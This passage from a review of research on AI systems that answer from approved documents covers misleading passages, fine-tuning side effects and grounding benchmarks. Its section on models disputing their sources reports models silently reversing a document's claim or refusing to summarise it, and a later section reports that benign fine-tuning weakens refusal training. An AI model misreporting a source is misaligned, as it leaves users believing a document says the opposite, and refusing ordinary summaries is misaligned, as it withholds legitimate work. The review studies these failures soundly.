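When the prompt contained only the out-of-scope passage, the instruction halved the number of misled answers, mainly by making the models decline. It also eliminated nearly all the correct answers, which the models had been giving from memory. Declining in such cases is the intended behaviour under a policy of answering only from approved text.

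The loss in the first row is harder to defend, because accuracy fell by seven points even though the correct passage was in the prompt. In almost all of the lost answers, the models chose a wrong option rather than refusing, and some of those options appeared nowhere in the passage. The longer instruction seems to have confused some models rather than made them more careful. Accuracy fell to 78% for Qwen3 8B and 81% for Qwen3 14B but stayed at about 99% for Gemma 3 12B and the largest Qwen model, so stronger models may avoid this loss.

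Canedo tried to make this comparison but could not, because the grounding instruction also prescribed an answer format and the automatic scorer treated free-form answers differently. Changing how the scorer parsed them reversed which instruction scored higher. Asking for a single letter avoids this problem but makes the task less like a real conversation.

### False text

False text misleads models far more often than out-of-scope text does. In the same experiment, the false passage made the models switch to the planted answer on 75.4% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. Part of the reason is that the models defer to a source that may well be more accurate than their memory. The prompt didn't indicate that the passage was unreliable, and a short, matter-of-fact statement about Nebraska's minimum wage in 1997 gives little reason for doubt.

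Setiawan tested whether an instruction to abstain protects models from false passages. For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", software changed the singer's name in a genuine passage from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, then placed the altered passage among four others that didn't contain an answer. The score is the percentage of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining, so even a correct answer counts as a failure.

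When explicitly told to abstain if the context was inadequate, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, but almost none when the evidence was missing. The rate ranged from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and question set. Asking the models to reason about the context first lowered the average only to 37.8%. The instruction tells a model to check whether the passages contain enough information, and a fluent false passage passes that check.

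Setiawan also classified the 2,350 answers that the models gave under misleading text, across five methods of deciding when to abstain. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were right. The share of right answers is low partly because the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly from memory alone, so in most cases they could not have corrected the passage from memory.

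One of the five methods used the model's memory as a check. The model answered once with the passages and once without, and abstained if it was confident in its unaided answer and the two answers disagreed. This cut the share of questions the models answered when the passages were false to 13.3%. But because the models' memory was unreliable, the check also made them refuse half of the questions they had previously answered correctly with good passages.

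Checking against something outside both the model and the passage worked better in a small test of Claude Opus 5. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked the model to look up a colour code assigned to an item, or to abstain. When the prompt held a retrieved record with a false code, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials. When added details marked the record as unchecked, the model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24. The same details made the model more hesitant about true records, and it gave the right code in 3 of 12 trials, down from 11 of 12.

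In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that could verify the assignment. The model used the tool every time and adopted no false codes in 96 trials. That run also changed the wording of the instructions, and the task was artificial, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives developers a reason not to assume that a "verified" or "unverified" label in the prompt will have the intended effect on a model.

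*HealthContradict* measures accuracy as the percentage of right answers over all cases, including those a model would have got wrong without a document. An incorrect document lowered accuracy by 13 points for GPT-4o and by 38 for GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt told the models to answer from the given document, so a model that followed this instruction perfectly would have done much worse. GPT-4o still answered 64.5% of the questions correctly despite the instruction and the incorrect document. It also used correct documents very well, which shows that a model can make good use of a correct source without always following an incorrect one.

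False text in the prompt can also mislead newer and larger models. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FakeContext-Bench, a test with 3,500 cases built on pseudoscientific theories. In one case, a user presents a home-made theory of mechanics in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, insists that it describes real objects, and works through three examples. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, but the theory gives 24.

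The test's score, the Reality Rate, leaves out answers that match neither the correct value nor the theory's:

Reality Rate = N_R / (N_R + N_C)

The Reality Rate is N_R/(N_R + N_C), where N_R is the number of correct answers and N_C is the number that follow the user's theory. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, 49.6% were correct, 40.4% followed the theory and 10.0% were of other kinds, so its Reality Rate was 49.6/90.0, or 55%. The other five frontier models in the September 2026 comparison scored between 14% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 45% (Kimi K3).

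These scores can't be compared with Setiawan's or Wang's, because each study uses a different denominator. FakeContext-Bench is also weaker evidence about approved documents than its title suggests. In a follow-up with smaller base models, removing the worked examples raised the Reality Rate by about 30 points, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5. Much of the effect therefore comes from the models' tendency to continue patterns in the prompt. A model may also interpret the question as asking for the next result under the theory, although the word "actual" should rule that out.

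### Conflicting texts in one prompt

A search often returns passages that disagree. When Wang and colleagues supplied both the correct and the false passage, the models chose the planted answer 21.0% of the time, far less often than with the false passage alone. The rate depended heavily on order, at 3.9% when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did.

GPT-4o showed the same tendency with the long health documents, scoring 94.5% when the correct document came first and 81.1% when it came second. Qwen 2.5 7B, however, did slightly better with the correct document second. In both experiments the documents followed the question, so the first document was also the nearest to it, and either position or nearness could explain the advantage. For a system that lists passages in order of relevance, the main concern is a false passage at the top of the list.

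The stricter instruction in *MisleadQA* told models to decline when applicable passages conflicted. They did so in 44.5% of cases on average, but this average is a poor guide to individual models. Gemma 3 12B declined 99% of the time and the largest Qwen model 7%. A developer would have to test the instruction on the model they plan to use.

Some conflicts between sources have a clear answer because one source outranks the other. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) tested models on 100 sales calls, asking whether each deal failed on budget, authority, need or timeline. In 31 calls, the sales representative assured the customer that the price or installation date would work, but the company's own price list or policy showed otherwise. Seven models from four providers accepted the assurance in 87–97% of those cases when they read only the transcript. They had no price list to consult,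 so this mainly shows that they didn't treat the seller's claims as needing verification.

With the company's records added to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini listed every real problem in 67% of calls, up from 58%. But the share of calls in which it listed exactly the right problems fell from 41% to 18%, because it also flagged sound deals as problems. Asking it to be more conservative lowered that share further, to 11%.

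Balakavi got 85% by having the model extract the products, quantities, stated budget and deadline from the transcript, then using ordinary software to compare them with the price list and policy. Using software for the comparison helped much less with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76% when it answered the same narrow questions itself, compared with 80% for the software. The sample is small and Balakavi works for a company, AmpUp, but the approach suits any approved source that consists of exact rules and numbers.

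### When a model disputes its source

In the experiments so far, models typically failed by trusting a bad text, but they can also fail by refusing to report what a text contains. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents to measure this. The documents in each pair are styled as reports of a large research study and differ only in their central claim. One makes a claim that models generally accept, and the other makes a conflicting claim. The models had to summarise each document in one sentence.

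Another language model then judged whether each summary was faithful, meaning that it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate note of disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of the documents with acceptable claims but to only 66.7% of those with claims it disputed. All the models showed some gap, and larger models in a family usually had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion. The gap nearly vanished on subjective topics, where the models had no firm belief.

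Silently reversing a document's claim can do much more harm than refusing to summarise the document, because the user is left believing that the document supports the opposite of what it does. A user who sees a refusal can go and read the document. On safety-related documents with disputed claims, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, after direct preference optimization, reversed it 46.9% of the time.

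The scoring is also strict about tone. A response counts as unfaithful if it changes "confirmed" to "claims" or adds "according to the document". Many editors would consider the latter ordinary attribution, and good practice for a source they doubt. When Zahraei and colleagues used 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful to 37–46% of them, but most of the failures were hedges like these. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses. The 66.7% figure for Claude is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model secretly rewrites a source.

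Claude did much worse when asked to reason before writing the summary. It was faithful to only 10.3% of the documents it disputed, often because it treated the text as a parody or thought experiment. Its faithfulness to the documents with acceptable claims also fell, to 42.4%, apparently because a model that looks for reasons to distrust a document will find them in sound documents too.

Zahraei and colleagues consider it an error to correct a source only when the user has asked what the source contains, such as by requesting a summary or an extract from a clinical note. A note-taker that replaces a patient's description of a symptom with something more medically plausible destroys information that a doctor may need. The researchers accept that a model should intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach.

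A chatbot that answers from approved leaflets falls between these cases. Suppose a misprint in a leaflet gives ten times the correct dose. Repeating it to a patient who wants a safe answer would be a serious failure. If the chatbot silently substitutes the right dose, it protects that patient but leaves the misprint for other readers, and the hospital doesn't learn that its chatbot is no longer answering from approved text. The better response is to give the leaflet's figure, state separately that it looks wrong, and send the patient to a pharmacist.

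How often a model should do this depends on how good the collection is. For a carefully approved one, the earlier arithmetic showed that second-guessing can gain only a few points of accuracy and can easily lose more. Silent correction is especially risky because a mistaken correction replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A mistaken warning does less harm, though frequent warnings would soon annoy a chatbot's users.

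Instructions can settle part of this by telling a model whether to report or advise, whether it may use its memory, and when to decline. Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. Across fifteen models, faithfulness on disputed documents improved by a median of 8.8 points, and GPT-4o improved by 17.5. But five models became less faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored more than 20 points lower on disputed documents than on documents with acceptable claims.

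The wording of the new instruction caused some of the drop in faithfulness. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a disputed claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. The new instruction forbade disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on one group of sensitive documents fell by 26.3 points. Asking the model to report the source's claim and note any disagreement separately would avoid that conflict.

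Rewording the instruction in a prompt cannot supply a fact that neither the text nor the model contains. In *MisleadQA*, models under the stricter instruction still gave the false passage's answer 69.4% of the time when they had no other text. They were following the instruction, because the passage applied to the question and the instruction barred them from correcting it. A developer who uses such an instruction relies entirely on whoever approves the text to make sure it is accurate.

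## Experiments on what models lose through curation

Curated training data can raise the scores developers track while making a model worse at things they don't test. People often call any such loss overfitting, a word that covers four different effects. A test that detects one of them can miss the others.

| Effect | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising the training set | The model reproduces its training answers but handles similar questions no better | Compare scores on training examples with scores on unseen examples of the same kind |
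| Forgetting | The model gets worse at something outside the training set that it could do before | Run the same outside tests before and after training |
| A changed habit | The model still has its knowledge and can still read, but leans more on one of the two | Ask the same question with no text and with text that contradicts the model's memory |
| A narrower range of answers | Repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike | Sample many answers and count how many differ in content |

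These effects can occur together, but they need different remedies. For instance, more examples of the same kind may reduce memorising, but they won't restore an ability that none of them exercises.

### Memorising facts without learning to use them

Even unseen questions can give misleading results if they take the same form as the training questions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught models the capitals of countries from plain statements, then tested whether the models could use those facts in decisions. In one set of runs, Llama and Gemma models trained on true statements answered every direct question correctly but failed most tasks that asked them to choose between options A and B.

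*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Changing the context around a fact during fine-tuning changes how the model later retrieves it, so it seems sensible to state each curated fact in several forms and hold out at least one for testing.

### Forgetting how to follow instructions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of forgetting in *Dancing in Chains*. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chatbot from 2023, to answer questions from documents and summarise them. The model became more faithful to the documents, but its score from GPT-4 for following open-ended instructions fell by 37.9%.

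Some of that drop came from shorter answers, since document tasks often have targets of only a few words. On a sample of general instructions, the score fell by 36.8% overall, but by 22.0% among answers whose length had hardly grown. Conversely, when the researchers trained a model on document tasks and then on general instructions, its faithfulness on summaries and written answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

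In *SelfAug*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG, a set of questions with retrieved documents, some of which don't contain the answer. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with SelfAug |
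|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, the trained task (−100 to 100) | −13.1 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| Financial questions with documents | 66.1 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 57.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.9 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics problems | 69.6 | 53.8 | 65.6 | 69.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.2 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

A developer who checked only general knowledge would conclude that the training had done almost no harm. The drop in the financial score is more worrying for grounded systems, because training on one set of document questions made the model much worse at another. Fine-tuning on a different retrieval dataset left the financial score at about 66, but full fine-tuning on it cut the coding score from 79.9 to 46.3. It seems hard to predict which ability will suffer, so it makes sense to test several.

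Larger models also became worse at following instructions. With LoRA training on CRAG, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's instruction-following score fell by 31 points, compared with 12 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Training on longer documents made the problem worse. Scores were 58.2 with training prompts of about 2,000 tokens and 50.3 with prompts of about 8,000. Model family also mattered, since Llama 3 8B lost only five points.

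SelfAug, shown in the last column, penalises drift from the original model, as self-distillation does. It applies the penalty only to predictions for the prompt's tokens, so the answers can still change. It recovered about half of the lost instruction-following score for the 7-billion-parameter model and about a third for the largest one.

Fine-tuning a model for a narrow service can cause losses that users will notice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a version of Qwen3 8B fine-tuned for nutrition. The original model acknowledged that a query wasn't about food 99.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the fine-tuned version. Across all the models in that comparison, fine-tuning lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points.

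Checking the training text for errors doesn't prevent forgetting. Tian and Rizoiu gave Qwen3.5 9B extra training on true statements about capitals, and its general knowledge score fell by about 4.1 points. Training on true statements about the spleen lowered it by about 7.8. Versions trained on false statements scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than those trained on true ones, so nearly all the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods. The extra training was further pretraining on plain text, so the size of the loss may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning.

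### Mixing data and stopping early

The most common remedy for forgetting is to mix general instructions into the curated set. Wu and colleagues found that mixing helped but did not fully solve the problem. They had the mixed-data model write several answers to each of a sample of prompts, scored the answers for faithfulness, instruction following and task performance, and trained the model on the best ones. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% over mixing alone, and instruction following held steady. A higher-quality set a third of that size raised faithfulness by up to 31.3%. The researchers chose the training answers with the same kinds of scores they used for evaluation, which probably makes the method look better than it is, although they also tested it on unseen datasets.

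Stopping training early limits the damage but usually gives up some improvement on the trained task. Over ten epochs on CRAG, the model's score on that task kept improving while its instruction following kept getting worse. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites evidence that a smaller learning rate also reduces the damage. It also cites a finding that average scores can hide gains and losses on individual examples. Comparing the old and new answers to each test question would reveal these changes and takes little extra work.

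### How instruction tuning can weaken reading

A model can also stop using an ability it still has. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that a model's reliance on supplied text first rises and then falls during instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on general requests and responses).

The experiments measured context reliance with prompts that contradicted what the model learned in pretraining. Some prompts contained biographies of real people with altered details, and others contained passages about invented world events. A third kind required an unfamiliar ending to a famous line, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The score was the percentage of answers that followed the prompt rather than the model's memory.

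Llama 2 7B's context reliance rose from 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to about 35%, while its average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving. One of them, SQuAD, is a reading test, but its passages agree with the facts, so a model can do well while relying partly on memory. The same rise and fall occurred in three model families and on three training datasets, and telling the model to prioritise the supplied text did not prevent it.

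This pattern doesn't look like ordinary overfitting, because the peak on the famous-lines test came well before the end of the first epoch. It doesn't look like ordinary forgetting either, because the benchmark scores were still rising. Newly memorised facts don't explain it, because the model's reliance on passages about capitals still fell when Goyal and colleagues removed every training example that named a country or capital.

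Their explanation distinguishes training examples where the model needs the passage to answer the question from those where it may already know the answer. If the passage is "Emmy loved playing violin" and the question is which instrument Emmy played, the model needs the passage. If the passage is "Einstein loved playing violin", the model may already know which instrument Einstein played.

For each example, the training loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the target answer. The push on the target's score is proportional to 1 − p, so examples that the model already answers well have little influence. In an invented case, p might start at 0.1 for Emmy and 0.8 for Einstein. The Emmy example then dominates, with a push of 0.9 against 0.2, and trains the model to attend to the passage. Later, p might reach 0.99 for Emmy and 0.9 for Einstein, and the Einstein example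 dominates, with a push of 0.1 against 0.01. The model can improve on that example by attending more to Einstein's name, which it already associates with the violin, and this leaves less attention for the passage.

Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with a single layer, trained on data in which at least half the examples need the passage. They tracked the share

M = p_text / (p_text + p_memory)

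where p_text and p_memory are the probabilities of the passage's answer and the remembered answer when the two conflict. M rises after the first training step and falls after the second. A further result shows that training also makes the model memorise the answers about people like Emmy, which gradually turns those examples into the other kind. The proof covers a much simpler system than a real language model, so the experiments with filtered data carry more weight.

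In those experiments, keeping only the examples that came with a passage did not stop the fall. Removing the 25% of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the passage almost stopped it. Applying the same filter to SQuAD's training data stopped it completely. The filter also lowered scores on the standard benchmarks, at least for the general dataset.

### A possible problem with filtering by model knowledge

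The filter that preserved the model's use of documents in its prompt removed examples that the model could answer from memory. Filtering by model knowledge keeps those examples and removes the ones that contain new information. If the training prompts include documents, filtering by model knowledge may therefore favour the examples that teach a model to stop using those documents.

This is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it. The main experiments on filtering by model knowledge used prompts without documents and did not measure context reliance. Such prompts might do less harm to context reliance, but the single-layer theory predicts that practice at recalling known facts also shifts attention towards the subject of the question. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on the unfiltered dataset and another on the filtered one, then give both copies passages that contradict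 their memory.

A developer may be able to use different curation rules for training prompts with and without documents. When a prompt has no document, there is a good case for keeping only claims that the model already gets right, since training on other claims may teach it to guess. When a prompt includes a document, the better examples may be those whose claims the document supports and the model doesn't already get right without it. The experiments so far are consistent with this split, but they don't test it.

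### Labelling the examples that need the text

Goyal and colleagues tried other remedies, with limited success. They added examples in which the passage and the target answer both contradict the facts, which penalizes a model for answering from memory. Adding examples equal to 10% of the original dataset improved reliance on altered biographies, but it did not improve results on the famous-lines test, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Updating only the weights that direct attention helped on the passages about invented events but not on the other two tests.

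*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai et al., 2025) traced a related problem to chat templates, the markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Most of the eight fine-tuned models tested were worse than their pretrained versions at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. When the researchers removed the template, much of the loss disappeared. The models had kept the ability, but the markers led them to pay less attention to the user's text.

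That comparison helps distinguish a changed habit from forgetting, and it also suggests a cause in the training data. Wang and colleagues scored each training response by how much a fine-tuned model attended to the user's words while producing it. At a threshold of 0.6, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular datasets counted as dependent on the user's text.

They addressed this by adding a special token to those instructions before training. Developers can then include the token in a prompt when they want the model to rely on the supplied text. Across nine pairings of model and dataset, the method raised SQuAD scores by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. One model improved far more on the hidden-sentence test, from 34% to 70%. The method has the advantage over filtering that it keeps all the training data.

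But it also lowered general conversation scores in three of the nine pairings, including one drop from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Wang and colleagues suggest that the token may also pick up other features of the labelled examples, such as their style, especially when there are few examples. They added the token to every test prompt, including the general ones, so a service that used it only with documents might avoid some of this loss.

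Newer models still have trouble with conflicting text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% when its prompt included irrelevant material and to 56% when the text conflicted with its memory. Training the model to pay more attention to conflicting statements considerably raised its scores on tests that reward following the text. However, *Task Matters* (2025) finds that relying more on context helps on some tasks and does harm when the model's own knowledge should prevail, so the value of such training depends on the service.

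### Training with and without documents

Developers can also change the habit deliberately. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, fine-tuned two versions of each of three base models on the same 29,000 examples. They inserted a relevant passage before each sentence of the target response for one version and left the passages out for the other.

On 11 question sets with documents in the prompt, training with passages raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points. The gain was 8.6 points on the two sets designed to expose poor grounding. Without documents in the prompt, the same training lowered accuracy. Average scores for general language skills were about the same, at 68.4 for the model trained with passages and 68.2 for the model trained without them.

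Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the model attends less to a supplied passage if it was trained without passages. After training with passages, the supplied passage received more attention than any other part of the input for 60.6% of the tokens in the model's answers. After training without them, the figure was 23.6%, and the model attended mostly to its own earlier words.

Adding a passage to a question also changed the model's hidden states more in the version trained with passages. The average similarity between hidden states with and without the passage was 0.55 for that version and 0.83 for the other, where a value near 1 would mean that the passage made almost no difference to the model's internal activity. These measurements fit the accuracy results, though attention alone doesn't prove that a passage determined the answer.

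Lee and colleagues then trained both versions on false answers. The version trained without passages memorised more of the falsehoods and lost more of its earlier knowledge than the version trained with supporting false passages. Putting the source in the training prompt may therefore limit the damage to a model's memory when the source is wrong. But the version trained with passages also followed false passages more readily when they appeared in a prompt, so documents supplied after training need at least as much checking as those used in training.

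These results are probably compatible with the fall in context reliance during training on SQuAD, where every example has a passage. Lee and colleagues compared two finished models, while Goyal and colleagues followed one model through training. A model trained with passages could read better than one trained without them and still read less well than it did at its earlier peak.

When the researchers trained the model to predict the passages as well as the answers, its accuracy with documents fell from 61.5% to 55.9%, presumably because it learned to memorize the passages instead of using them.

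For a service that must answer questions both with and without a document, one experiment varied the share of training examples with passages from 0% to 100%. A 50/50 mixture gave the best balance. Using two separate models did slightly better, averaging 56.7 compared with 55.6 for a single mixed model. Software sent a question to the passage-trained model if the prompt contained a document and to the other model if it didn't.

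A gain of 1.1 points may not justify running two full models, but a lighter version with LoRA gained 1.5 points over its own mixture. The routing rule also looks fragile outside the experiment, which assumed reliable and relevant documents. If a passage were on the right topic but lacked the answer, the rule would send the question to the model that is worse at recalling the answer. The passage-trained model's lead also shrank as the researchers added passages to the prompt, possibly because irrelevant ones misled it more easily.

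### A narrower range of answers

Fine-tuning usually makes a model's answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of one model from pretraining through later training. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the version trained to reason before answering and 38% in the other. The paper attributes the larger loss to training responses that came from only two teacher models and resembled one another.

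*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the diversity of OLMo 2 7B's output fell at every stage, from supervised fine-tuning through preference training to reinforcement learning. The 2026 comparison of two versions found a less regular pattern, in which reinforcement learning restored some diversity to the reasoning version on most tasks. Some of the variety in a base model's output is probably text that nobody would want, so less diversity isn't always worse for the user.

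Neither experiment filtered data for factual accuracy. Researchers have measured the refusals and lost detail that such filters cause, but apparently not how varied the remaining answers are. There is reason to expect less variety, because the filters for long answers use a single language model to rewrite or join the surviving claims. This could give the training data the same uniformity as responses from a small number of teachers. Using several models for the rewriting might help, and developers could check for lost variety by sampling answers to the same prompts before and after training.

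Retrieval can have the opposite effect. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways. They split the responses into claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated

D = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim accounts for 97% of the total and three others for 1% each, D is about 1.2.

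The models' average diversity score was about 940 when they answered from memory and about 1,600 when they had retrieved web passages. Ordinary web search still scored higher than every model, with 3,110 for up to 40 search results per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model.

Countries whose search results were more diverse gained more from retrieval, with a correlation of 0.73. An approved collection is usually much less varied than the open web, so it may produce a smaller gain or even a loss. Wright and colleagues also varied which relevant passages the models received. A service that sends the same approved text with every question loses that source of variety. A comparison between an approved collection and the open web would settle the question, but none appears to exist.

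Their score also doesn't check whether claims are true, so an invented fact raises it just as a real one does. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and examples that a model offers, and accepts that more isn't always better. A patient who asks for the maximum dose of a medicine needs one answer, but a student who asks for examples of great physicists needs a model that doesn't always name Einstein.

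### Changes in safety behaviour

Chatbot developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can weaken that training even when the new data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely reduced a model's safety. Filters for toxic content can't catch such examples because they contain nothing toxic.

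*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on school mathematics problems weakened the safety behaviour of a Llama 2 chat model. It also describes an experiment in which the harmless examples that weakened safety most tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. Checking claims against a source wouldn't remove such examples, and many manuals and leaflets are full of these formats.

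*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical became safer than the models it was based on, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The Meditron3 family had made good use of correct health documents in the earlier prompt experiments, so a model that uses documents well does not necessarily behave more safely.

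Some of the loss may come from how developers clean their data. Wang and colleagues removed refusals from two of their training datasets so that the models wouldn't refuse too often. The aim is reasonable, but this filtering also removes examples of when to refuse. A developer could delete only the needless refusals, keep refusals of harmful requests, and then test the trained model on both harmful and harmless requests.

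Supplying documents can change a model's safety behaviour without any training. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval on more than 5,000 harmful questions and found that retrieval can make a safe model unsafe even when the documents are safe.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan (2026) separated the possible causes by testing five open models in four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contains the harmful answer, with related documents that lack it, and with random safe documents. Models that behaved well without documents did not always behave well with them. Harmless documents led to unsafe answers in some models but not others.

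These experiments don't settle how a service with a small approved collection would behave. Telling the model to answer only from the text might prevent many harmful answers by making it decline. But some approved documents are themselves sensitive, such as a leaflet listing a medicine's toxic dose. Developers could run the same four conditions on their own collection, before and after any fine-tuning, because a model that passed its safety tests as an ordinary chatbot may fail them when given documents.

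## Tests of deployed systems that answer from approved material

The experiments so far mostly changed one thing at a time. A deployed system combines a model, an instruction, a search step and a collection of documents, some of them years old, and its users phrase their questions however they like. Tests of whole systems measure the combined effect but seldom show which part caused an error. This section therefore starts with the simplest case, in which the model receives one document and only has to read it.

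### Reading a single document

Google DeepMind (2024) built FACTS Grounding, a set of 1,719 examples that tests whether a model answers from a supplied document. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to answer only from the document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts, replaced the models that judge the answers, and added separate tests of memory and web search.

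Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each answer as a whole. An answer passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The judges also fail answers that are too vague to meet the request, since a model could otherwise score well by writing almost nothing. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

The search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. Another model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it right, wrong or not attempted. The last column below is the total minus the right answers and the declined questions.

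| Model | Answers grounded in the document | Right from memory | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 17.9% |

The memory and search questions are deliberately hard, so these are not everyday error rates. But a model that scores better in one column doesn't always score better in the others. Gemini 3 Pro scores far higher than its predecessor on memory and search, but slightly lower on keeping to a supplied document. Perhaps a model with a better memory adds more facts from outside the document, but Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit that explanation, because it has the weakest memory in the table and only the fourth-best grounding score.

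Claude also gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro on the search test, though fewer right ones too, because it declined 16.9% of the questions and Gemini declined 4.4%. Under the scoring rule that penalises errors, Claude scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about five and a half times the credit for a right one. A penalty that large could well be appropriate in a hospital.

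By March 2026 the top grounding score was 76.17%, for GPT-5.2, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards. The judges are too unreliable to conclude from this score that GPT-5.2 strayed from its document in a quarter of its answers. Developers have released several generations of models since then.

Cheng and colleagues checked the judges against human ratings of 320 answers. The published rates imply that people accepted 252 of these answers and rejected 68. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 210 of the good answers and 35 of the bad ones, while GPT-5 passed 183 and 22. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers, a model that never left its document would score

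(210/252 + 183/252) / 2 ≈ 78%

and a model that strayed in every answer would still score about 42%. On that reckoning, 76% is close to the highest score anyone could get. The mistakes can't be that uniform, though, or o3 would hardly have scored 36%, unless the judges also failed many of its answers as too vague. A gap of thirty points between two models probably reflects a real difference in how they use documents. The score itself is a poor estimate of how often a model makes things up.

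### Developers' own error rates

Developers can test their models on real conversations, which outsiders rarely see. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model respond. OpenAI then counted how many responses contained any error and how many repeated the flagged one.

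Astra made substantially fewer errors by these measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, but it is unclear which test produced those figures. OpenAI warns that it expects much higher rates on flagged conversations than in ordinary use, because these examples are especially likely to cause errors.

This kind of test has a second problem. It uses conversations in which earlier models made errors, so a new model can look better merely by making different ones. The results for the previous release are consistent with this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. The count of all errors is therefore more useful than the count of repeated errors, though it may also overstate the newer model's improvement.

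Neither of these 2026 tests separates answers written with search from answers written without it. The best figures for that comparison are from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The company tested several models on requests for long factual answers and measured the percentage of claims that were wrong. On the biography prompts from FActScore, the rates ran from 1.0% to 5.7% with browsing and from 3.7% to 37.7% without it. Browsing made much less difference on questions about general concepts, where the rates were 0.6% to 4.5% with it and 0.8% to 5.9% without. The group tested without browsing included two extra models, so the ranges are only roughly comparable. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model's training data usually contains a lot about a general concept and very little about an obscure person, so search adds more information about the person.

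Real conversations were harder than these test sets. On ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5's answers averaged 7.2 correct claims, so it made roughly one wrong claim in every three answers. Anyone comparing products needs to know whether a "hallucination rate" counts claims, answers or only answers with major errors, because the same model's rate can differ greatly depending on which is counted.

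### A closed collection for midwives in Zanzibar

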